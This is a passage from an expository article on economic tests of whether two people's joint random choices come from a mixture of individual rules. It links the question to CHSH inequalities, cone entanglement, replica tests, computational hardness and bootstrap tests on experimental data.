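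Requiring a joint probability to be nonnegative also restricts the total weight of a group of cards, those that combine either of two rules for Ann with either of two rules for Bob. The eight cards in the CHSH group do not have this form, as the scattered −1s in the table show. To find their total weight, we need to combine data from all four pairs of menus in a way that no product of a restriction on Ann and a restriction on Bob does.

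Signed mixtures remain just as flexible when both people must be rational. Chambers and colleagues show that signed mixtures of pairs of rankings can reproduce any joint choice rule that satisfies marginality, whatever the number of alternatives.

Abramsky and Brandenburger prove the equivalence for physical measurements, regardless of which ones an experimenter can make together. Richard Feynman had suggested that the quantum world differs from a classical probabilistic one only in that probabilities would somehow have to go negative. The theorem implies that negative probabilities can produce every no-signalling table, including the counterexample, which no quantum system can produce, so they do not single out quantum mechanics.

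### When one person's mixture is always unique

Kashaev and colleagues prove that the separable restrictions are complete exactly when at least one person's permitted rules give a unique representation, meaning that each probabilistic rule in that person's model comes from only one mixture of them. Equivalently, none of that person's permitted rules is a weighted sum of the others, even if weights can be negative. The permitted rules are then the corners of a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The theorem assumes that mixtures of each person's permitted rules can produce every probabilistic rule for that person if negative weights are allowed. With two menus of two options, this assumption requires at least three of the four deterministic rules to be permitted, and the representation is unique only when exactly three are.

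If both people may use any rule, the condition holds only when one of them has a real choice on at most one menu. This is why nonnegativity, adding-up and marginality were enough when Bob had a single menu. With more than two people, the representation must be unique for all but at most one of them.

To prove that uniqueness is sufficient, suppose that Ann's representation is unique and that a joint choice rule satisfies all the separable restrictions. We can then build the cards by taking Ann's rules one at a time.

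1. **Find a formula for each of Ann's weights.** Because the representation is unique, the weight on each of her rules c is a fixed weighted sum of her choice probabilities, Σ h_c(x) ρ(x). One of the restrictions on Ann is that this sum cannot be negative.
2. **Apply the formula while holding Bob's choice fixed.** For each choice y that Bob can make, let w_c(y) = Σ h_c(x) ρ(x, y). If a box of cards exists, this must be the probability that Ann's half carries the rule c and Bob takes y from his menu.
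3. **Check Bob's restrictions.** Any restriction on Bob has the form Σ k(y) ρ(y) ≥ 0. Combining it with the restriction from step 1 gives Σ k(y) w_c(y) ≥ 0, which is one of the separable restrictions. For each c, the numbers w_c(y) therefore satisfy every restriction on Bob, including the one that all his menus have the same total.
4. **Fill in Bob's halves.** Call this common total t_c. If it is zero, no card carries c. Otherwise, dividing the numbers w_c(y) by t_c gives a probabilistic rule that satisfies all of Bob's restrictions, so some mixture of his permitted rules produces it. Multiplying the weights in that mixture by t_c gives the weights of the cards that carry c.
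5. **Check the result.** According to these cards, the probability that Ann takes x and Bob takes y is the sum of w_c(y) over the rules c that take x. By marginality, the numbers ρ(x, y) for a fixed y have the same total on each of Ann's menus. The weights w_c(y) therefore reproduce them, and the cards fit the data.

The proof fails without uniqueness because no single formula gives Ann's weights. We could still find weights for her rules separately for each of Bob's menus, but a rule's total weight might differ from one menu to another. In the counterexample, the rule (a, v) has a total weight of 1/2 when Bob faces {a, b} and zero when he faces {v, w}. *Non-classical correlations in quantum mechanics and beyond* (2018) gives a similar direct proof in geometric terms.

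### Forbidding one of Ann's rules

Kashaev and colleagues work out the case in which Ann may not use the rule (a, w) but Bob may use any rule. Ann's square then shrinks to a triangle. Her weights are ρ(a) on (a, v), ρ(w) on (b, w) and the remaining ρ(v) − ρ(a) on (b, v).

Suppose a researcher observes the following joint choice rule.

| Ann \ Bob | a | b | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
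| b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| v | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| w | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Applying the three formulas to each column gives w_c(y). The row for (a, v) is the observed row for a, the row for (b, w) is the observed row for w, and the row for (b, v) is the observed row for v minus the observed row for a.

| Ann's rule | Bob takes a | Bob takes b | Bob takes v | Bob takes w | Total for each menu |
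|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, v) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| (b, w) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (b, v) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

No entry in this table is negative, and in each row the entries for Bob's two menus have the same total. Among the couples in which Ann follows (a, v), Bob takes a with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and v with the same probability. Since he may use any rule, we can fill in his half of these cards with an independent lottery for each menu. The other two rows work in the same way, so the joint choice rule is separable.

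The only new condition is that the last row cannot be negative, or

ρ(v, y) ≥ ρ(a, y) for each of Bob's four choices y.

Kashaev and colleagues call this monotonicity. They also list the condition ρ(b, y) ≥ ρ(w, y), but the two conditions are equivalent under marginality. A joint choice rule in this model is therefore separable exactly when it satisfies marginality and monotonicity. The CHSH inequalities still hold, but they impose no further restriction. The counterexample already fails monotonicity, since Ann takes a and Bob takes v half the time, but they never take v together.

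### Why uniqueness is necessary

The other half of the theorem is that if neither person's representation is unique, some joint choice rule satisfies all the separable restrictions but cannot come from a box of cards. Kashaev and colleagues take this from a geometry theorem in *Entangleability of cones* (Aubrun, Lami and colleagues, 2019).

A cone here is a convex set that contains every nonnegative multiple of each of its points. We can turn Ann's set of probabilistic rules into a cone by including all such multiples, and do the same for Bob. We can then combine the cones in two natural ways. The smaller combination contains every sum of products of a point in Ann's cone and a point in Bob's, and these are the multiples of separable joint choice rules. The larger combination contains everything that satisfies all the products of a restriction on Ann and a restriction on Bob. Aubrun and colleagues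 prove that the two combinations are equal if and only if a linearly independent set of points generates at least one of the cones. For choice rules, this condition is unique representation.

Mathematicians had long known that the condition is sufficient, and Barker had conjectured about 40 years earlier that it is also necessary. Isaac Namioka and Robert Phelps had already proved the conjecture when one cone has a square cross-section. This case covers Ann when she has two menus of two options and may use any rule, so an entangled joint choice rule exists for any partner whose representation is not unique. *Universal entangleability of non-classical theories* (2019) extended the result to all cones with flat faces. A finite list of deterministic rules always gives such a cone, so the theorem about choice does not depend on the result for all cones.

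Aubrun and colleagues prove the general case by finding a version of the counterexample inside any two cones whose representations are not unique. Each such cone contains a smaller one whose cross-section is a four-cornered shape called a kite. A linear map sends the whole cone into one with a square cross-section, so that the kite lies inside the square without touching its corners. They then combine the two kites by a formula that resembles the counterexample. The result satisfies all the products of restrictions, but it violates an inequality based on CHSH when they treat the coordinates of each square as two measurements with two outcomes each.

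The proof shows that entangled joint choice rules exist in such a model. It does not imply that any real pair of people will produce one, or that most rules that satisfy the separable restrictions are entangled.

### Random utility for two people

Suppose now that Ann and Bob both follow rankings and that a researcher observes every pair of menus. Chambers and colleagues call a mixture of pairs of rankings separable random utility. The separable restrictions in this model are marginality and the condition that no joint Block–Marschak polynomial is negative. These polynomials are

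q(x, y | A, B) = Σ (−1)^(|A′∖A| + |B′∖B|) ρ(x, y | A′, B′),

where the sum runs over all menus A′ that contain A and B′ that contain B. If the joint choice rule is a mixture of pairs of rankings, q(x, y | A, B) is the share of couples in which Ann ranks everything outside A above x, and x above the rest of A, while Bob ranks everything outside B above y, and y above the rest of B.

These conditions also imply random utility for each person separately. Each of Ann's own polynomials is the sum of the joint polynomials over everything Bob can choose from his full menu. The joint polynomials are nonnegative, so Ann's are too, and Falmagne's theorem applies to her.

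A couple who rank pairs of alternatives jointly can choose consistently and still violate the conditions. Suppose Ann's alternatives are a and b, Bob's are c and d, and they rank the pairs (b, d), (a, c), (a, d), (b, c) from best to worst. They choose (a, c) when Ann has only a and Bob has only c, and also when one of them gains a second option, but they switch to (b, d) when both do. The polynomial for (a, c) is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Marginality also fails because, when Ann has both a and b, she takes a if Bob has only c but b if he also has d. Chambers and colleagues leave open whether a mixture of such couples that satisfies marginality must also be a mixture of pairs of separate rankings.

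With three alternatives, one person's random utility representation is always unique, so the separable restrictions are complete. Li (2022) proves this in *Dynamic Random Choice* for a person who chooses in any number of periods, where the periods take the place of Ann and Bob. For two periods, the main condition has the same form as the inequality that combined Ann's regularity with Bob's for the menus {x, y} and {x, y, z}.

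The left-hand side of that inequality is the weight on the pair of rankings in which both people rank z first, x second and y third. Relabelling the alternatives gives a similar formula for each of the 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. If all 36 weights are nonnegative and marginality holds, they form the only mixture that fits.

Li also allows the last period to have any number of alternatives, as long as every other period has exactly three. Marginality and nonnegative joint polynomials are still sufficient, though the mixture may no longer be unique. This agrees with the general theorem, under which one person may lack a unique representation. An earlier draft of Li's paper stated the result without limiting the number of alternatives, and Li acknowledges in a footnote that this was wrong.

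A counterexample by Chambers and colleagues with four alternatives, relabelled here, shows why a limit is necessary. Ann and Bob each choose from menus formed from a, b, c and d. In half of all couples, both partners follow the ranking abcd, and in the other half both follow badc, except when both face {c, d}. Then Ann takes c and Bob takes d in half of the couples, and they do the reverse in the other half.

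Marginality holds, since Ann and Bob each still take c from {c, d} half the time. Every joint polynomial equals 0 or 1/2, so none is negative. But on the menus {a, b} and {c, d}, Ann and Bob behave exactly as in the main counterexample, with c and d in place of v and w. No box of cards can produce that behaviour, whether the cards carry rankings or any other rules.

The two mixtures in this example are Fishburn's two populations, which choose with the same frequencies although they have no ranking in common. Bob's menu determines which population describes Ann's choices. If he faces {a, b}, her choices fit the ranking abcd when he takes a, and badc when he takes b. If he faces {c, d}, they fit abdc when he takes c, and bacd when he takes d.

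### Uniqueness in the model and uniqueness in the data

With four or more alternatives, the separable restrictions are still enough for some data. Chambers and colleagues prove that marginality and nonnegative joint polynomials are sufficient whenever at least one person's observed choice frequencies have a unique random utility representation.

Suppose Ann's frequencies show a population split between the rankings abcd and bacd, which is one of the unique cases. Her ranking must then be abcd whenever she takes a from the full menu, and bacd whenever she takes b. Bob's choices on those occasions therefore show how he behaves given each of her rankings. Marginality and the joint polynomials guarantee that random utility holds for Bob in each group, so we can fill in his halves of the cards.

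In general, the proof uses Turansick's analysis of the network in which each ranking is a route. If the representation is unique, each ranking in the mixture has a link that none of the others use. The joint polynomials for that link describe Bob's behaviour when Ann has that ranking.

Kashaev and colleagues make the stronger requirement that the representation be unique for every probabilistic rule in one person's model. Researchers can check this before they collect data, and if it holds, no joint choice rule that satisfies the separable restrictions can be entangled. Chambers and colleagues' condition concerns only one person's observed choice frequencies. If it holds, the observed joint choice rule is not entangled, although others in the same model may be.

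Kashaev and colleagues call uniqueness necessary in the sense that, without it, the separable restrictions are not complete across the whole model. Many joint choice rules are still separable without it. If Ann and Bob choose independently, for example, their joint choice rule is separable even if neither has a unique representation.

The weaker condition is hard to rely on in practice. With four or more alternatives, Ann's representation can be unique only if at least one of her Block–Marschak polynomials is exactly zero. Estimates from a finite sample cannot establish that a polynomial is exactly zero, and under logit all of the polynomials are positive.

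A theory has to exclude some rules in advance to meet the stronger condition. A convention that selects one mixture from the many that fit, such as Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu's known order, is not enough, because Ann's possible frequencies still fill the whole square and so the counterexample still satisfies the separable restrictions.

### Joint logit

Marginality does imply separability in the two-person version of logit, which Chambers and colleagues call the joint Luce model. In this model, the probability that the two people choose x and y is proportional to a positive number m(x, y). Marginality on the menus where Bob has a single option implies that m(x, y) = u(x)v(y). The two people then choose independently, so their joint choice rule is separable. Each person follows ordinary logit, which is a case of random utility, so the joint rule can be produced by drawing a ranking for each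 person at random and having each choose their highest-ranked available option.

The result holds because m(x, y) stays the same whatever else is on the menus, and because the data include menus with a single option. Without those menus it fails, as the softened counterexample with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1 shows. Its sixteen probabilities can serve as the numbers m(x, y). They sum to one for each pair of menus, so the model reproduces the table. Marginality holds across the four pairs of menus, but the CHSH sum is 2.4. With the same numbers, Ann would choose a from {a, b} 80 percent of the time if Bob's only option were a, and 20 percent if it were b. This violates marginality, but a researcher who always gave Bob two options would not observe it.

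## What would a complete test look like?

A complete test accepts every joint choice rule that some box of cards can produce and rejects every other one, even when neither person's mixture is unique. Economists and physicists have found several such tests, which differ in how much computation they take and how much we can learn from them about behaviour.

### Searching for a mixture

The most direct method is to look for the cards. Ann's matrix of zeros and ones becomes a larger matrix A, with a column for each kind of card and a row for each pair of choices from each pair of menus. Given the observed joint probabilities ρ, the problem is to

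find weights ν ≥ 0 such that Aν = ρ.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The weights automatically sum to one because the probabilities for each pair of menus do. Ann and Bob's case has sixteen unknown weights and sixteen equations.

The program grows quickly with the number of alternatives, n. There are n! rankings, so two people who both follow rankings have (n!)² kinds of card. The table assumes that a researcher observes every pair of menus in which each menu has at least two alternatives.

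| Alternatives per person | Pairs of rankings | Joint probabilities | Most cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 81 | 36 |
| 4 | 576 | 784 | 324 |
| 5 | 14,400 | 5,625 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 518,400 | 34,596 | 16,900 |

The last column is the number of independent equations. If any mixture fits the data, some mixture with at most that many kinds of card also fits. Someone who has found such a mixture can therefore prove the rule is separable by listing a small fraction of the possible cards, and anyone can check the list by addition.

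Allowing irrational rules makes the program much larger. With four alternatives and every menu observed, each person has 20,736 deterministic rules, so two people have about 430 million pairs of rules. The program also grows with the number of people and periods. One person whose ranking of four alternatives can change in each of three periods has 24³ = 13,824 possible sequences of rankings. In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev and colleagues build the large matrix from one small matrix per period, which reduces the work of setting up the program, but the number of columns still grows exponentially with the number of periods.

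### Checking every weighted sum

If the program has no solution, there is always a weighted sum of the joint probabilities that proves it, because the sum is at least zero for every card but negative for the data. Li turns this fact into an axiom called joint coherency. The axiom adapts a condition that Stephen Clark published in 1996, which goes back to Bruno de Finetti's 1937 work on probability.

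We can think of the coefficients as prizes, possibly negative, attached to several joint observations, such as "Ann takes a from {a, b} and Bob takes w from {v, w}". A card's total is the sum of the prizes for the joint choices it prescribes. Joint coherency requires that if no card has a negative total, then the sum of the prizes, each multiplied by the observed probability of its joint observation, is not negative either.

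The mismatch form of the CHSH inequality is an example. A mismatch counts as 1 for each pair of menus, except when both menus are {v, w}, where it counts as −1. No card has a negative total, but the observed total in the main counterexample is −1.

The two-person form of the axiom of revealed stochastic preference has the same content. It requires that no sum of joint probabilities exceed the largest value that sum can take on a single card. Chambers and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient when two people follow rankings, and Kashaev and colleagues proved the same for any number of periods.

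Both axioms are complete, but they mostly use sums to restate the requirement that the data come from a mixture. Marginality has a meaning we can state without algebra, but the axioms have no meaning until someone specifies the coefficients. Stoye quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that restrictions of this kind are "difficult to interpret". A researcher who tries a thousand sums and finds no violation still hasn't shown that the rule is separable.

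Even a single sum can take a lot of work, because we need its largest value over all cards. If Bob may use any rule, we can take each of Ann's rules in turn and, for each of Bob's menus separately, pick the choice that makes the sum largest. If Ann and Bob each have ten menus of two options, we go through Ann's 1,024 rules instead of 1,048,576 pairs of rules.

### Inequalities for more menus

A finite number of these sums imply all the others. When each person has two menus of two options, this finite set consists of the CHSH inequalities, together with nonnegativity and marginality. A third menu for each person adds a new kind of inequality.

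Suppose Ann and Bob each have three menus, each with a first and a second option. Bob takes the first option from each of his menus a third of the time. The table shows how often Ann takes the first option, and how often they both do.

| Ann's menu | Ann takes the first option | Both do, Bob facing menu 1 | Both do, Bob facing menu 2 | Both do, Bob facing menu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
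| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

With marginality, these numbers determine all 36 joint probabilities, and none is negative. There are nine ways to select two of Ann's menus and two of Bob's, and each selection has eight CHSH inequalities. All 72 inequalities hold, so by Fine's theorem, cards can reproduce the data for any two of Ann's menus and any two of Bob's.

No box of cards can reproduce all of the data at once. Consider the cards on which Bob's half prescribes a first option:

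- If it does so for his menu 1, Ann's half must prescribe the first option from all three of her menus.
- If it does so for his menu 2, Ann's half must prescribe the first option from her menus 1 and 2 and the second option from her menu 3.
- If it does so for his menu 3, Ann's half must prescribe the first option from her menu 1 and the second option from her menu 2.

These requirements on Ann contradict one another, so no card can belong to two of the groups. Each group makes up a third of the box, so the three groups together fill it. Ann would then always take the first option from her menu 1, but she does so only two thirds of the time.

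An inequality expresses the same conflict. Let Jᵢⱼ be the probability that both take the first option when Ann faces menu i and Bob faces menu j, and let pᵢ and qⱼ be their individual probabilities of taking it. Every card satisfies

J₁₁ + J₁₂ + J₁₃ + J₂₁ + J₂₂ + J₃₁ − J₂₃ − J₃₂ ≤ p₁ + 2q₁ + q₂,

as we can confirm by going through Ann's eight rules. In the example, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 5/3.

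Finding all such inequalities means finding every flat face of the set of separable rules. This set has 16 corners in 8 dimensions with two menus each, 64 corners in 15 dimensions with three, and 256 corners in 24 dimensions with four. In 15 dimensions, 15 corners are enough to determine a face. There are about 160 trillion ways to pick 15 corners out of 64, compared with 12,870 ways to pick 8 out of 16. Most of these do not give a face, and good algorithms avoid trying them all, but Stoye calls the general conversion from corners to faces "computationally prohibitive". According to Kashaev and colleagues, a general list of these inequalities for any number of menus, alternatives and people was still an open problem in August 2026.

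Even a known inequality can mislead if the data violate marginality slightly, as estimates from finite samples almost always do. Adding terms that equal zero under marginality gives another version of the same inequality. These terms are not exactly zero in real data, so Patra, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn in *No-signalling-projection-invariant Bell inequalities* that the data can satisfy one version and violate another. For menus with two options, they identify a standard version whose value stays the same when we replace the data with the closest probabilities that satisfy marginality. The CHSH inequalities already have this form when written as sums of correlations.

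### Adding copies of Bob

Kashaev and colleagues avoid the list of inequalities by imagining several copies of Bob, each in a separate room and able to face any of Bob's menus. They test whether there is a joint choice rule for Ann and all the copies that satisfies marginality and in which Ann and each copy choose with the probabilities observed for Ann and Bob. If there is such a rule for k copies, they call the observed rule k-marginalizable.

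Separable rules always pass, because if Ann's and Bob's choices come from a box of cards, we can photocopy Bob's half of each card and give one copy to each Bob.

Conversely, if Bob has two menus, passing the test with two copies of him is enough to prove separability. Given a joint choice rule for Ann, Bob 1 and Bob 2, we can construct the cards as follows.

1. **Ask each Bob about a different menu.** Give {a, b} to Bob 1 and {v, w} to Bob 2. Their two answers together form a complete deterministic rule for Bob, such as (a, w).
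2. **Find how common each rule is.** By marginality, the two Bobs' joint choice probabilities do not depend on Ann's menu. Each rule c₂ therefore has a single probability P(c₂).
3. **Fill in Ann's half.** For each of Ann's menus, the extended rule gives the probability of each of her choices when the two Bobs' answers form the rule c₂. Draw her answers to different menus independently with these probabilities.

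The weight on a card with the rules c₁ and c₂ is then

ν(c₁, c₂) = P(c₂) × P(c₁ takes its choice from {a, b} | c₂) × P(c₁ takes its choice from {v, w} | c₂).

These cards reproduce the data. For example, if Bob faces {a, b}, we can ignore Bob 2's answer; Bob 1 and Ann then choose with the observed probabilities. The same construction works however many menus Ann has, with one factor for each. We need one copy of Bob for each of his menus.

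The construction works because two copies can face both of Bob's menus at once, which one Bob cannot.

The main counterexample fails the test. Suppose again that Bob 1 faces {a, b} and Bob 2 faces {v, w}. If Ann faces {a, b}, she always matches both Bobs, so they always match each other. If she faces {v, w}, she always matches Bob 1 and never matches Bob 2, so the Bobs never match each other. Someone who saw only the two Bobs' choices could therefore tell which menu Ann had, which violates marginality.

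The same reasoning gives the exact limit for the softened counterexample, in which Ann and Bob follow the pattern with probability 2α for each pair of menus. If Ann faces {a, b}, she matches both Bobs with probability at least 4α − 1, so the two Bobs match each other with at least that probability. If she faces {v, w}, the two Bobs mismatch with probability at least 4α − 1, so they match with probability at most 2 − 4α. Both bounds can hold only if 4α − 1 ≤ 2 − 4α, or α ≤ 3/8, which is the limit we found from the CHSH inequalities.

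The test would be useless if the copies could react to Ann. We could then let Ann choose first, tell every copy her menu and choice, and have each copy draw its own choice with the probabilities observed for Bob in that situation. This would reproduce any joint choice rule that satisfies marginality, with as many copies as we like. *Monogamy of Correlations vs. Monogamy of Entanglement* (2009) proves more generally that, without marginality, any correlations can be shared in this way. The test therefore requires that the probabilities of the copies' joint choices not depend on Ann's menu.

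### Where the test comes from

Physicists had used the same idea for particles. *Local Hidden Variable Theories for Quantum States* (Terhal, Doherty and Schwab, 2003) considers a pair of particles, one measured by Alice and one by Bob. Suppose the quantum state of the pair extends to Alice's particle and several interchangeable copies of Bob's, one for each measurement Bob might make. The paper proves that the original pair then violates no Bell inequality, however many measurements Alice can make. Bob could make each measurement on a different copy, so his measurements amount to a single large one, and a Bell inequality can't be violated when one person has only one measurement. The paper's formula for the mixture is the one we used for the cards.

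*General properties of Nonsignaling Theories*, by Masanes, Acín and Gisin, extends this result from quantum states to any probabilities that satisfy marginality. It also shows that a rule is separable exactly when Bob can have any number of copies. The core of the replica test was therefore already known in physics.

Kashaev and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker requirement. Only the average over the copies must reproduce the observed rule, so Ann may behave differently with Bob 1 than with Bob 2. With two menus, two copies are still enough. The previous construction gives one box of cards if Bob 1 answers {a, b} and Bob 2 answers {v, w}, and another box if they swap menus. Neither box has to fit the data on its own, but an equal mix of the two does, because each Bob then gives half the answers for each menu.

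This version comes from a theorem that Aubrun, Müller-Hermes and Plávala (2022) prove in *Monogamy of entanglement between cones*. Physicists use "monogamy" to mean that Ann cannot be entangled with an unlimited number of Bobs. The theorem extends this to convex sets in general and determines when a finite number of copies is enough.

### How many copies are enough?

According to Aubrun, Müller-Hermes and Plávala, k copies are enough for every possible partner exactly when Bob's set of probabilistic rules is a product of at most k simplices. If Bob may use any deterministic rule, the set is a product of one simplex for each menu, so the required number of copies equals the number of menus. If he has two menus and one of his four rules is forbidden, the set is a triangle, which is a single simplex, so one copy, the original Bob, is enough. This agrees with the result on unique representation.

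The guarantee can fail when Bob must follow a ranking. Suppose he chooses from each of the three pairs formed from x, y and z. Without restrictions, his eight possible rules are the corners of a cube, and three copies are enough. Requiring a ranking excludes the two rules that choose in a cycle. But if we ask three copies about one pair each, their combined answers may still form one of these excluded rules, even if each copy's own choice probabilities fit random utility.

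Removing the two cyclic rules cuts two opposite corners off the cube and leaves a solid with eight triangular faces. The only three-dimensional products of simplices are the tetrahedron, the triangular prism and the cube. This solid is none of these, so no fixed number of copies is enough for every partner. If the researcher also observes the menu {x, y, z}, Bob's set becomes a simplex and one copy is enough. With four alternatives and every menu observed, Bob's 24 possible rankings are the corners of a 17-dimensional shape. A product of simplices with 24 corners has either 23 dimensions or at most 12, so again no fixed number of copies is enough for every partner.

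This leaves open the case of two people who both follow rankings. The theorem covers partners whose possible behaviour forms any convex set, but some finite number of copies might be enough for the partners that arise in random utility.

An unlimited number of copies gives a complete test if the extended rule also satisfies every combination of the restrictions on Ann and on each copy. With very many interchangeable copies, we could give each menu to a large group and record how often they take each alternative. These frequencies would give a probabilistic rule for Bob that satisfies his restrictions and is therefore a mixture of rankings. Given that rule, Ann's choices would be independent of any one copy's choice, so the joint choice rule would be separable. Aubrun, Müller-Hermes and Plávala make this argument precise with de Finetti's theorem on interchangeable random quantities.

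In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev and colleagues apply this sequence of tests to random utility over several periods, with copies of a period instead of copies of Bob. They compare it to a 1963 result of Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf, in which replicating an economy shrinks a set of possible allocations until only the competitive ones remain. A rule that fails the test for any number of copies is not separable, but a rule that passes for a finite number may still not be separable.

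The linear program for pairs of rankings is still a complete, finite test, and we can shrink it by replacing Ann's rankings with one set of her Block–Marschak polynomials for each of Bob's rankings. If none of the polynomials is negative and the flows balance, then rankings for Ann exist by Falmagne's theorem. With six alternatives each, this reduces the number of unknowns from 518,400 to 192 × 720 = 138,240.

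### How hard is the problem?

Kashaev and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Leonid Gurvits that a related problem, deciding whether a quantum state is separable, is NP-hard. The problem remains hard even if a method may give wrong answers very close to the boundary of the set of separable states. Because the result concerns quantum states rather than choice rules, it does not by itself show that testing choices is hard.

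We can see the difficulty for choices more directly. Take a network of points joined by links, and try to divide the points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This problem, known as maximum cut, is NP-hard. Now give Ann and Bob one menu of two options for each point. Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the option that a card prescribes for point i, and for each link between points i and j add

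(Aᵢ − Aⱼ)(Bᵢ − Bⱼ).

Multiplying this out gives a weighted sum of correlations, like the CHSH sum. Each link contributes at most 4, and the total is largest when Ann and Bob give the same answers and separate as many links as possible. Finding the bound on this sum therefore solves the maximum cut problem. A standard theorem in optimization implies that a fast separability test would also give a fast way to find such bounds, so testing separability is NP-hard too.

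NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of menus grows, so small problems can still be easy and many larger ones may still have quick answers. The hardness also depends on both people having many menus. If Bob has only a few, the replica test stays small no matter how many Ann has, because we need only one copy of Bob for each of his menus and don't need to list Ann's rules.

We also do not need the whole extended rule, which would contain more than 200 trillion probabilities for Ann and ten copies of Bob with ten menus of two options each. To construct the cards, we use only the case in which each copy faces a different menu. The unknowns are then the probabilities of each combination of Ann's choice and Bob's rule, for each of her menus. There are 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 of them, compared with 1,048,576 in the direct search for pairs of rules. Each extra two-option menu for Bob doubles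 the number of unknowns, but an extra one for Ann adds only 2,048.

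## How is separability tested on data, and what have the tests found?

A linear program can check whether known probabilities come from a box of cards, but a researcher only has frequencies from a sample, and these almost never fit any box exactly, even if a box produced them. Suppose Ann takes a half the time whatever Bob's menu, and a researcher watches her 100 times with each of his two menus. She might take a 52 times with one menu and 47 with the other. Two such counts typically differ by about seven through chance alone. Marginality requires the two frequencies to be equal, so an exact test would reject her data.

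### Measuring the distance to the nearest mixture

The usual solution is the distance test that Kitamura and Stoye developed for random utility, in the version of their paper that appeared in 2018. It rejects separability only if chance would rarely put the observed frequencies so far from the nearest mixture. With ρ̂ for the observed frequencies and n for the number of observations, the statistic is

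T = n × min ‖ρ̂ − Aν‖²,

where the minimum runs over all weights ν ≥ 0. The double bars tell us to take the gap between each observed frequency and the one that the cards would produce, square it, and add up the squares.

The softened counterexample with α = 0.4 has a CHSH sum of 2.4. The nearest separable rule has α = 3/8, so each of the sixteen probabilities differs by 0.025 and the squared distance is 16 × 0.025² = 0.01. If 1,000 observations matched the counterexample exactly, T would be 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If a box of cards produced the data, the squared distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so T stays about the same size as the sample grows; otherwise, T grows with the sample.

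How large a T chance can produce depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. The researcher therefore estimates a critical value by resampling the data, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Find the mixture nearest to the data, but give every kind of card at least a small weight. This mixture stands in for a population in which separability is true.
2. Draw many new samples from the original observations, with replacement. The differences between their frequencies and the original ones are examples of sampling error.
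3. Add each of these errors to the frequencies of the mixture from step 1, and compute the statistic again with the same minimum weights.
4. Take as the critical value the number that only 5 percent of these simulated statistics exceed. The p-value is the share of them that are at least as large as T.

The minimum weight matters when the data satisfy an inequality only narrowly. The inequality might hold as an equality in the population, and sampling error would then violate it in many samples. The minimum weight allows for this by making the test more conservative. Researchers reduce it as the sample grows, usually according to the number of observations for the pair of menus with the fewest. The bootstrap also requires the matrix A to satisfy a geometric condition, which Fang and co-authors discuss in a 2023 paper on very large systems of this kind.

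In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) uses Kitamura and Stoye's theory, which he calls the established standard for random utility models, to test whether single people and people in couples have the same preferences. Hubner rejects this hypothesis in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household data, but the test does not address whether two people choose separately.

A large T does not show which restriction fails. To find out, we can split the squared distance into two parts by Pythagoras' theorem. The first part is the squared distance from the data to the nearest numbers that satisfy marginality, and the second is the squared distance from those numbers to the nearest mixture. Entanglement can contribute only to the second part.

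### Why observations per pair of menus matter

A CHSH sum combines four averages, each estimated from a separate set of occasions, so a poor estimate of any one makes the sum unreliable. With α = 0.4 and 250 observations for each pair of menus, the sum exceeds the bound by 0.4 and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.10, so the excess is easy to detect. If 970 of the 1,000 observations came from one pair of menus and ten from each of the others, the standard error would be 0.44, larger than the excess. Adding menus also spreads the data more thinly, since ten menus on each side make 100 pairs.

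In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev and colleagues tried the test on simulated consumers who face one of two budgets in each of two periods. With between 200 and 20,000 consumers for each pair of budgets, the test wrongly rejected true mixtures 3.4 to 5.4 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent. They also simulated a rule that violates marginality, because some choice frequencies move from 1/2 to 2/3 when the other period's budget changes, and the test rejected it in every sample.

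### Three choices between lotteries

The same paper analyses an online experiment from 2018 in which 2,135 people chose between lotteries. One lottery paid 0 or 50 tokens with equal probability, and another paid 10 or 30 tokens with equal probability. The third was an even mix of these two, so it paid 0, 10, 30 or 50 tokens with probability one quarter each. Everyone faced all three pairs of lotteries once, in random order, and received the payment from one of their choices. About 356 people faced each of the six possible orders.

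For 8 percent of the participants, the three choices formed a cycle, which no fixed utility can produce. But three choices are a weak test of consistency. Only two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so someone who tossed a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Kashaev and colleagues then let each person draw a new ranking of the lotteries for every choice, with any correlation between the draws. The first, second and third choices take the place of different people, and each card lists one ranking per choice, giving 6³ = 216 kinds of card. Each menu appears in each position in two of the six orders, so marginality requires nine pairs of frequencies to agree. The test did not reject this model (p = 0.72).

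The test rejected the version in which every ranking must follow expected utility (p < 0.001). Expected utility places the mixed lottery between the other two, so it permits only two of the six rankings. Both versions use a separable draw, and the one that permits more rankings fits the data, so the rejection is due to the restriction to expected utility.

The p-value of 0.72 is only weak evidence that these choices are separable. Because nobody faced the same menu twice, the data never contain the four combinations of menus that a CHSH inequality compares. A longer inequality links all six combinations that people faced on any two of their choices. If an entangled pattern held equally often for each combination, it would have to hold more than five sixths of the time to violate this inequality. The paper reports that the test has high power in simulations of this experiment with 10, 175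 or 350 people for each order. But the simulated violations used choices that were independent of one another and failed the triangle condition for rational choice, so the simulations do not measure how well the test would detect entanglement.

The publication list of Aguiar, one of the paper's authors, gives no journal for this analysis, but the experiment appeared in *Quantitative Economics* in 2023.

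### Sumo wrestlers who meet again

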